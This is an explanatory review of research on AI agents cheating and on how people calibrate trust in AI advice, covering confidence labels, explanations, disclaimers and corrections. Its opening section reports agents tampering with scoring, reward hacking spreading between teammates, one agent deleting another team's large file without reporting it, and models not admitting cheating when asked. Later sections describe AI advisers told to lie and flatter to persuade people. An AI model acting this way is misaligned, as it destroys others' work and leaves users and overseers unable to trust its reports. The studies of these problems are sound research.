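An agent can also break rules that no user thought to state. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

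| Model | Share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest task capability score of the nine models that Oh, Do and colleagues tested, but it cheated in about one run in seven. A user who had seen only the capability score would have had no warning of the cheating. Cheating can even make an agent look more capable, because if it goes undetected, the agent appears to have done the work.

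The small differences at the top of the table may not mean much. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low rate of cheating in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Someone who has watched an agent work honestly alone for a month has therefore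 learned little about how it will behave in a team.

Asking the agent is not a dependable check either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes experiments in which models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Unreliable answers are a particular problem for "act and report", because the user may have to rely on the agent's own account to catch a mistake.

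### When the AI judges the person

Companies can also use language models to decide how much to trust people. A bank might ask one how much to lend a woman facing eviction. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models from OpenAI and Google with human participants. In five scenarios, the models and participants rated a manager, set the size of a loan, chose a donation, and decided how many days to travel with a guide and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The person described varied in competence, benevolence and integrity, and in age, gender and religion. The models' answers came from 43,200 simulations.

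Both models and people usually made more generous decisions about competent and honest people, but the models reacted much more strongly. When the description of the manager changed from low to high competence, the models' ratings of competence rose by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57. The gaps between models and people were similar for benevolence and integrity.

People also tended to merge the three qualities into a general impression of a good person, so someone who seemed competent also seemed kinder and more honest. The models rated the qualities more independently, which fits Mayer and colleagues' theory better than the human answers do. This doesn't make the models better judges, because each description stated the person's qualities in words, and a model can score those words separately without any insight into character. The models also gave benevolence more weight than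 people did, so a kindly worded application could sway them more easily.

Some models favoured older or male loan applicants, or changed the donation according to religion. Human participants showed these biases more weakly and less consistently. The models also differed, sometimes even in whether they counted benevolence for or against a borrower, so a bank that switched models could change who gets a loan.

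### Access by verification

When a system infers trust from conversation, as Sedoshkin's companion does from politeness and openness, users who know what raises the score can produce that evidence on purpose. For dangerous capabilities, a company can instead ask for evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and life sciences research that is available only to vetted organisations. Security teams can also apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program for advanced capabilities on several other models.

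A companion's trust formula would probably score a friendly attacker too high and a brusque security researcher too low. Verification is more likely to tell them apart because it checks who they are and what they need the model for. But it is slower and may exclude a capable researcher who has no organisation behind her. It can also fail if an attacker steals a vetted customer's account or an employee misuses one.

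Vetting the customer gives no evidence about the agent's reliability. A security team with full access would still have reason to review an agent's changes to a live system. Anthropic recommends this review for high-stakes changes, even in auto mode.

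## Do people adjust their trust to how often an AI is right?

A user has to find out when an AI is wrong to match their trust to its reliability. One way to find out is ground-truth feedback, which means learning the correct answer after making a decision. In recent experiments, people's reliance on an AI tracked its past accuracy only when they had this feedback.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people repeatedly consulted an AI adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data.

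### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. A separate group of students got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

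Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers set the AI adviser's record in the first four conversations by telling it which answer to argue for, so that it was right four times, twice or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

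Some people would switch without being persuaded, simply because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimated that chance from the participant's original confidence, *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{chance of switching} = \frac{1 - c}{2}$$

The probability of switching by chance falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about. Confidence averaged just over 20%, so about 40% of participants would have switched by chance.

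The table shows how often the adviser won people over on the fifth question in the first three experiments.

| Experiment | Participant's original answer | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

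### With feedback

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. They relied more on the adviser that was always right than on the one that was always wrong, though the gaps on either side of the 80% were not statistically reliable by themselves. The difference came partly from falling reliance on the poor advisers. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with students, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

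Still, 61% is a lot for an adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions. Participants' own original answers had been right on two of them, so anyone guided by the record would have kept their original answer to the fifth. Participants rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so in the terms used for automation, their trust had fallen further than their reliance.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The adviser's fifth answer was always false, and participants had started with the correct answer, in which they were 95% confident on average. The 67% figure is therefore the share of people whom a previously reliable adviser persuaded to give up a correct answer. Their trust fitted the evidence they had, but relying on the adviser made them wrong. A good record is evidence about the next answer only if the process that produced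 the earlier answers hasn't changed, and here the researchers had changed the adviser's instructions.

Some participants in this experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without arguing for it. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but the pattern was similar when participants got feedback. They followed the hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if earlier hints had been wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may learn whether the AI's answer is a useful clue without forming anything like a relationship with it.

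### Without feedback

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded. In the second experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% of people and the always-right one 90%. In the third, the always-wrong adviser persuaded more people, 48% to 38%, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

People did notice some of the errors. On the first question in the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 88% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. Afterwards, they estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others. But they relied on all three advisers equally when they reached a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

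The design also gave participants very little evidence of the adviser's accuracy. Whether the adviser was always right or always wrong, it agreed with each participant twice and disagreed twice. Without the correct answers, participants could tell the two cases apart only by the quality of the arguments. Earlier studies of human advice, which Jones and colleagues cite, found that people could sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, for instance by noticing whether the adviser confidently agreed with them. This works if people's own answers are usually right, but the experiment used questions that each participant had got right half the time.

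Outside the laboratory, people can partly replace feedback with what they already know, but mainly on subjects they know well. Across the four experiments, people who had rated their confidence at 90% were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's argument when it was true than when it was false. At 50% confidence, the difference was about 1 point. Confidence is an imperfect guide, though, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The woman facing eviction is asking about the deadline because she doesn't know it, so she is unlikely to recognize a false answer.

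### How far each answer moves people

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people's expectations of an AI change after each piece of feedback. Its 240 participants, all American adults, each did ten questions on grammar checking, ten on travel planning and ten about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or use the AI's answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

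The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose someone starts a task with a belief *p* that the AI will be right, held as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier answers. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the belief should be:

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{Sp + c}{S + c + f}$$

If *p* is 70% and *S* is 10, one wrong answer should lower the belief to 7/11, or about 64%. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by only about half as much as the rule requires, which here would be 3 points instead of 6.

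Even someone who followed the rule perfectly would need a long time to become calibrated. After all ten grammar questions, three of which the AI gets right, the rule gives the same person (7 + 3)/20, or 50%, still 20 points above the AI's true accuracy of 30%. Someone who moves half as far would finish at about 60%. More participants might have become calibrated if the tasks had been longer.

The average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback, while the rest moved by about 95% of the prescribed amount. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they expected, so a mistake by an AI they thought excellent would be more likely to change it than another correct answer would. Someone whose estimate stayed the same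 may still have learned something, but rounded their answer or grown tired of the question. The 95% figure is also limited because it includes only estimates selected for having changed.

Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. When their belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a bias, because a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems too strict, since the same AI did all three tasks and its bad grammar might reasonably raise doubts about its travel plans. But the carry-over limits functional specificity, and it could do harm where accuracy differs sharply between tasks. A chatbot's good record on painkillers could make the woman more willing to believe the legal deadline it gives her.

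### AI advisers and human ones

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether people prefer advice from machines or from humans. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, especially after watching the algorithm make predictions, and even when they had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after both made the same mistake. But in six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called "algorithm appreciation". The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

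The two findings are compatible, since people could start with high expectations of an algorithm and then lose trust in it sharply when it errs. The type of task also matters. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with over 80,000 participants, in which people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and didn't think the decision required attention to them as individuals. Many patients, for instance, want a human doctor even if an AI diagnoses skin cancer more accurately. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes people who only judge advice from those who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a "human superiority effect".

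Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers directly. They recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, and gave them all feedback. Some talked to OpenAI's GPT-5 and others to another participant, who was told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five questions, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

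The next table covers only questions on which the adviser disagreed. The first column comes from the group whose adviser was right half the time, because that adviser's first answer was about equally likely to be true or false, like every adviser's fifth answer.

| Adviser | First question, before any record | Fifth question, after four right answers | Fifth question, after two right and two wrong |
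|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 50% | 51% | 45% |

People relied heavily on the AI before they had any evidence about it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI "starts high and is lost rather than gained". Their evidence that trust is lost is stronger than their evidence that it isn't gained. Their preregistered test found no significant rise in trust for an AI with a perfect record (from 83% to 90%), but the first questions in that test included more true answers than the fifth ones did. The fairer comparison in the table, which they added later, does show a rise. Trust that starts at 74% also has more room to fall than to rise.

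The AI's track record affected people more than the human's did. This partly fits algorithm aversion, since mistakes reduced the AI's influence more than the human's. But even an AI that had been wrong half the time persuaded people at least as often as a human with the same record.

The experiment does not show that people prefer machines as such. The researchers called every adviser "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI. The AI's messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers, who were not experts. Even when arguing for the correct answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A physics teacher might have done much better. The questions were also impersonal, which suited the AI, according to the first meta-analysis.

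### Mistake or deception?

In the first experiment, participants estimated fairly well how often the adviser had been wrong, but they were less successful at working out why. They rated, on two seven-point scales, how likely it was that its false statements were errors and that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. Participants gave the always-wrong adviser an average of 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction. The two ratings were also almost equal for each of the other two advisers.

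In Mayer and colleagues' terms, error is a failure of ability and deliberate deception is a failure of integrity, and the two call for different responses. If a chatbot gets a legal deadline wrong because it doesn't know the court's rules, the woman can stop asking it about law and still use it for recipes. If a landlords' association has instructed it to give tenants false deadlines, its skill makes it more dangerous, and its correct answers about recipes may keep her using it. In the first experiment, advisers that had been right four times out of four then persuaded people to accept a false answer 96% of the time. A record of correct answers measures ability but is poor evidence of integrity, because a deceptive adviser can build one too.

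Participants thought both explanations were likely, so the ratings don't mean they believed the adviser was honest. They probably couldn't have judged much better. Four wrong answers in a row suggested deception, because an adviser guessing on two-choice questions would get all four wrong only one time in 16. But the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so an adviser that shared common misconceptions might also miss all four. The consent form had warned participants that the study involved some deception, which could have made them more suspicious of every adviser.

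People may also rely more on an adviser that seems to mean well, even if it is no more accurate. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics in all the conversations and found that when the AI flattered someone who disagreed with it, the odds of persuading them were about 1.8 times as high, holding the other tactics constant. They did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who were already changing their minds. However, flattery in the AI's first message also predicted persuasion, after the researchers allowed for how the participant had opened the conversation.

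### How far the results generalise

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used a broader group of adults, but everyone in it received feedback, so the finding that people can't calibrate their trust without feedback comes entirely from students. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and people might check more carefully when a mistake could make them miss a court deadline. The conversations in the first experiment lasted only 1.2 minutes on average.

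The models, GPT-4.5 (which OpenAI has since withdrawn) and GPT-5, are also old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. Ordinary chatbots usually aren't trying to defend their mistakes, so the rates of persuasion are probably higher than in everyday use.

Everyday use is harder in another respect, because most chatbots are wrong much less often than these advisers, which gives users less evidence to learn from. If a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers, there is a 77% chance that a user will see no mistakes in five answers. Feedback in the experiments was also immediate and certain, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's advice and loses an appeal may never know whether the advice was to blame.

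### Six months of experience

Five short conversations can't show whether people become better calibrated after months of use. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents in successive rounds. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%.

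Each round included the same four mathematical problems. The hardest asked people to find the most profitable plan under a set of constraints.

| Hardest problem | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT | 41% | 44% | 64% |
| Thought the solution was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Gave the correct answer | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Confidence rose by 30 points while accuracy stayed level. If experience alone brought calibration, the two should have moved closer together.

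It would be wrong to subtract one row from the other, though, because they describe different groups. The survey meant the question about confidence for people who had used ChatGPT, while the last row counts everyone who gave an answer. In principle, the ChatGPT users could have been right more often than the rest. But this can't explain the whole gap. The 94% in round 3 corresponds to 15 people out of 16, and only 11 of all 23 respondents got the problem right, so at least four of the 15 were wrong. (One summary table in the paper gives 13% accuracy for that round, but 11 out of 23 is 48%.)

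The survey can't show that experience caused the overconfidence, because the respondents changed between rounds and there was no comparison group without AI. Other answers suggest that some people were becoming more cautious. The share who felt able to check the solution to a difficult problem fell from 86% to 68%. But for the hardest problem, the share who thought they could prove the solution correct rose from 67% to 80%. Hümmer and colleagues argue that AI has moved the difficulty from finding a solution to verifying it. Their survey is too small to establish that, but its results fit the experiments, since people get little feedback from using a tool every day if nobody checks its answers. Displays of the AI's confidence and explanations of its answers are attempts to make up for that missing feedback.

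### Following advice and confiding

Jones and colleagues found high reliance from the first conversation, whereas many users of companion chatbots say their trust grew over weeks. The findings may differ because the two kinds of study observed different acts, following advice and confiding. Following wrong advice on a physics puzzle does no harm, but telling a chatbot about an affair or an illness gives a company information that the user can't take back. Because confiding is riskier, someone might accept a chatbot's answer at once and take a month to tell it a secret, even if their trust stayed at the same moderate level.

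Another difference is that people in the interviews had chosen a companion app and mostly stayed with it, whereas participants in the experiments were given an adviser and couldn't switch.

It is not settled whether following an AI's advice and confiding in it are separate, because Jones and colleagues did not study confiding and the interviews did not check whether people followed correct advice. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, willingness to follow a chatbot's advice and comfort with sharing intimate information rose together, though the advice was about relationships, not physics puzzles. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, warn that people with high attachment anxiety, who tend to fear rejection, may favour algorithms irrationally and adopt wrong suggestions. If these people also confide early, following and confiding would go together for them, even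 if they don't for most users.

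## Which interventions bring reliance closer to reliability?

Feedback on what the correct answers were helps people match their reliance to an AI's record, but it often comes too late for the decision at hand. Designers have tried giving users confidence scores, explanations and warnings before they decide, or slowing them down so that they think for themselves. Many of these measures change how much people rely on an AI, but few have made people better at telling its good advice from its bad.

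### Less reliance or better reliance?

Suppose people follow 70% of an AI's good advice and 50% of its bad advice. A warning then puts them off a fifth of what they would have followed, so the figures fall to 56% and 40%. A study that counted only bad advice would report a success, although people have become no better at spotting it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use a ratio that exposes the difference:

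$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{share of good advice followed}}{\text{share of bad advice followed}}$$

Dividing the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice they follow gives a ratio of 1.4 both before and after the warning. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. If they had still followed 70% of the good advice after the warning but only 35% of the bad, the ratio would have risen to 2. A high ratio doesn't always mean that people use advice well, because someone who follows 10% of the good advice and 5% of the bad also scores 2 while rejecting most of the good advice.

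Whether general caution helps depends on how often the AI is right. If half its advice is good, the warning in the example leads people to follow 7 fewer good pieces of advice and 5 fewer bad ones in every 100. If 90% is good, they follow about 13 fewer good pieces and 1 fewer bad one. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong much more often than most chatbots, which makes caution look more useful than it would be in everyday use.

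Bo and colleagues gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two photographed jars. People answered, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. The researchers chose the advice so that bad advice was as common as good. Accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but it would have reached 62.1% if people had always ended with the right answer when either they or the AI had given it. On the jars, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. It would have been 29.0% if people had always used the closer of their own first estimate and the AI's.

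Each participant saw either plain advice or advice with one change: a disclaimer added, uncertain words highlighted, or the final answer removed so that the reader had to work it out. Overall, these changes reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not improve the ratio.

### Confidence scores

Unlike a general warning, a confidence score can show users which answers need checking. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

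In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven the labels were reversed, and on five the label was medium.

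Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the advice was correct, and by only 2 points when it didn't. People who started with a wrong answer mostly switched to the correct advice if it had a high-confidence label, but mostly kept their answer if it had a low-confidence one. When the advice was wrong, a high-confidence label also led more people to abandon correct answers.

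Participants seem to have followed the labels without knowing whether the labels were reliable. The high and low labels fitted the advice 8 times out of 15, so they were barely more informative than a coin toss. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed which labels were calibrated, because they rated that advice slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). This evidence is weak because the puzzles in the two sets were different and people rated high-confidence advice as more useful in general, so a different mix of labels could produce a gap that small. The experiment also can't show that labels are better than no labels, because all the advice had one.

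In an earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups differed only in the AI's average stated confidence.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
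| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Understating the AI's confidence did about as much damage as overstating it, because it led people to reject good advice, while overstating it led them to accept bad advice. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that the AI was misstating its confidence.

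In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. People with the overconfident AI followed bad advice less often than before, but they also rejected good advice more often, and their results did not improve.

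When the AI overstated its confidence by 10 points, people trusted its predictions less, rating them 4.4 compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the predictions were as accurate as before. The sensible response would have been to subtract 10 points from its stated confidence and keep using it. People received the disclosure and the feedback together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them caused the fall.

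### Highlighting uncertain words

Some systems mark the uncertain parts of an answer. Bo and colleagues coloured words according to the probability GPT-4o assigned them as it generated the answer. They used a stronger red for words with a probability below about 37% (a log probability of −1) and pink for the remaining words below about 61% (−0.5).

These probabilities measure how likely the chatbot is to choose each word, not how likely its claims are to be true. A chatbot might give "within" and "inside" equal probabilities before "14 days", and so highlight a harmless preposition, while it gives the wrong number a high probability and leaves it unmarked. The woman facing eviction would then check the preposition instead of the number.

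Highlighting made people better at rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, and the ratio did not reliably improve. On the jars, they became less willing to adopt good estimates in full.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports the opposite effect on reliance. It compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations an answer describes, and on the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often overall, but no better at detecting its errors. This may be because unmarked words look as if someone has checked them. Marking relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They relied on the AI's own uncertainty marks instead of checking elsewhere, so they would be more likely to miss an unmarked error.

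### Ranges of outcomes at work

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied gig drivers, who had their own earnings at stake, whereas people doing puzzles for a researcher lose little by trusting the wrong advice. On seven days over two weeks, the drivers used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn, based on what other drivers had made in the same city.

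Chen and colleagues assigned 51 drivers to four designs. The first showed average earnings for the week, and the second showed them for each day. The third added the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings as pessimistic and optimistic figures. The fourth showed the same range but replaced "you will earn" with what a driver following the schedule would earn on average.

The researchers expected the ranges to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible, but the ranges increased it. A range may prevent a driver from treating an ordinary slow day as a mistake by the tool. The daily estimates and the hedged wording also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low.

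However, greater willingness to rely on the tool isn't evidence of better judgement. The study did not test whether drivers followed good recommendations and ignored bad ones. It also counted anyone who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, though some may have been busy. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished.

Trust also depended more on favorable results than on accuracy. Drivers trusted the tool more when they thought they had earned at least as much as it predicted, and that group included drivers for whom the estimate was far too low. In Chen and colleagues' model, which holds the actual shortfall or surplus in dollars constant, this difference in trust shrinks from 0.42 points on a five-point scale on the first day to zero between the fourth and fifth days. If that pattern is real, drivers came to trust the tool through familiarity, whether or not its estimates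 had come true.

Other ways of showing uncertainty can lower trust. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) describes a study in which blurring parts of a data graphic made people doubt the data. Srivastava, one of the researchers, says that if showing uncertainty lowers trust, "there's no reward for including it". The graphics did not involve AI, but an AI company would have a similar incentive. If it wants its product to seem trustworthy, it may prefer ranges to blurring, or leave the uncertainty out, regardless of which would help users most.

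### Explanations

Designers add explanations so users can check how an AI reached its answer. But an AI can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and a user may have nothing else to judge it by. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisers that argued for a false answer persuaded far more people to switch to it than advisers that only named it, even though the arguments contained no true reason to switch.

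Fregosi and colleagues describe two errors from earlier research that people make when they judge advice by the quality of its explanation. They can accept wrong advice because the explanation makes it look reliable, or reject correct advice because the explanation is incoherent. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, add that explanations seem to influence reliance mainly when they are easy to interpret, relevant to the task and consistent with how people expect the system to reason. An explanation could therefore be especially persuasive when it repeats a misconception the person already holds. If the woman already believes that weekends don't count towards her deadline, an explanation that leaves them out of the calculation will seem right to her, even if the court counts them.

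An explanation may not describe what the AI did. Explanations produced after the fact often come from a second, simpler model that approximates the AI. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the simpler model matched the AI exactly, the AI would already be open to inspection and would need no separate explanation. If it doesn't match, the explanation may be wrong. They argue that researchers should stop trying to build users' trust through such explanations, and would rather have experts test the system's predictions against real outcomes.

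This is a strong argument against treating an explanation as proof, but an approximate explanation can still expose an error. If a heat map suggests that a skin-cancer classifier relied on a ruler beside the mole, a doctor has good reason to distrust the result, even if the map is rough. Explanations are most likely to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they make the answer easier to check. A link to the court's own rule would help the woman more than three paragraphs of reasoning about it.

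### Admitting weaknesses

A company can also tell users in advance where its system goes wrong. The study of skin-lesion verdicts by Ventura and colleagues tested this by giving its five groups different introductions to the AI. One group saw no examples of its output. Another saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

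People who learned of this weakness rated their trust in the AI's verdicts at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among those who had seen no examples. They also estimated its accuracy about 6 points higher. Ventura and colleagues count the study as partial support for disclosing limitations, because in some comparisons the groups also differed in how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance.

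But those groups also differed in whether they had seen examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the weakness. It rated its trust only about 2 points lower than the group that learned of the weakness, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The higher trust may therefore have come from seeing how the system worked. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference either. Participants only rated the verdicts and did not have to act on them, so the study provides little evidence about reliance.

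Bo and colleagues tested a much simpler disclaimer. It told people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might lack information about their circumstances. On the logic questions, this was the only one of their three changes that significantly improved the ratio. People followed bad advice less often and good advice more often.

This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both good and bad advice, so it gave no information about which was which. It may have prompted people to check. That would also explain why it didn't improve the ratio on the jars, since people can reread an argument but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. The result might also be a false positive. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times across their three changes and two tasks, and at the usual 5% threshold, each test has a one in 20 chance of a false positive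 if nothing worked. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied such methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which Ventura and colleagues cite. According to Ventura and colleagues' summary of the evidence, requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's reduces overreliance and can improve the combined result, even when the AI also explains its answer.

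Having people answer before they see an AI's advice doesn't stop them from following bad advice. Everyone answered first in the studies by Bo, Fregosi, Li and their respective colleagues, and people still followed a good deal of bad advice. They might have followed more without that step.

Bo and colleagues therefore tested an additional obstacle. On the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it. On the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so people had to do it themselves to get the AI's estimate. This made people better at rejecting bad advice on both tasks. But on the jars they also became less likely to move towards good estimates at all, and the ratio did not reliably improve on either task. Some people may have decided that the AI's answer wasn't worth working out.

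People also took significantly longer with the obstacle. That may be worthwhile when they ask about a legal deadline, but few would accept it for every question they ask a chatbot. People can get used to frequent interruptions, too. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more approval prompts, even though each prompt required them to stop and decide.

### Correcting mistakes

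None of these measures prevents every mistake, so a system may also need a way to catch errors and show that it has done so. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when an AI corrects a human expert. In a simulation, 157 people played students choosing courses with an academic adviser. For some, the adviser missed an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book or consulting an AI, or an AI flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

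The table shows how willing participants were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who checked the schedule | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| An AI that the adviser consulted | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| An AI that monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Mistakes lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to return. People did not detectably trust the AI more for catching the mistakes. Willingness to return seemed to drop less with automatic monitoring, but Kim and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three arrangements in the effect of a mistake, though their study could have missed a modest one.

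This asymmetry may be rational. Participants had seen the adviser make a mistake, but one successful correction is little evidence of how many mistakes the AI would miss. Trust in the adviser and AI as a team also fell on two of the three questions about it. The team had produced a correct schedule, but the adviser could still make a mistake that the AI fails to catch. Participants never had to judge for themselves whether to accept or reject advice, so the study can't show whether visible corrections help people tell good advice from bad.

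The result gives experts a reason to hide such corrections from clients. An adviser may lose a client's trust if software catches an error in front of the client, while a less careful adviser whose errors go unnoticed keeps it.

When the AI itself makes a mistake, people's trust may fall more than their reliance. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of trust in AI under risk or uncertainty, and only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to errors and then measured their reliance. In that study, reliance fell less than stated trust, as it did in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues.

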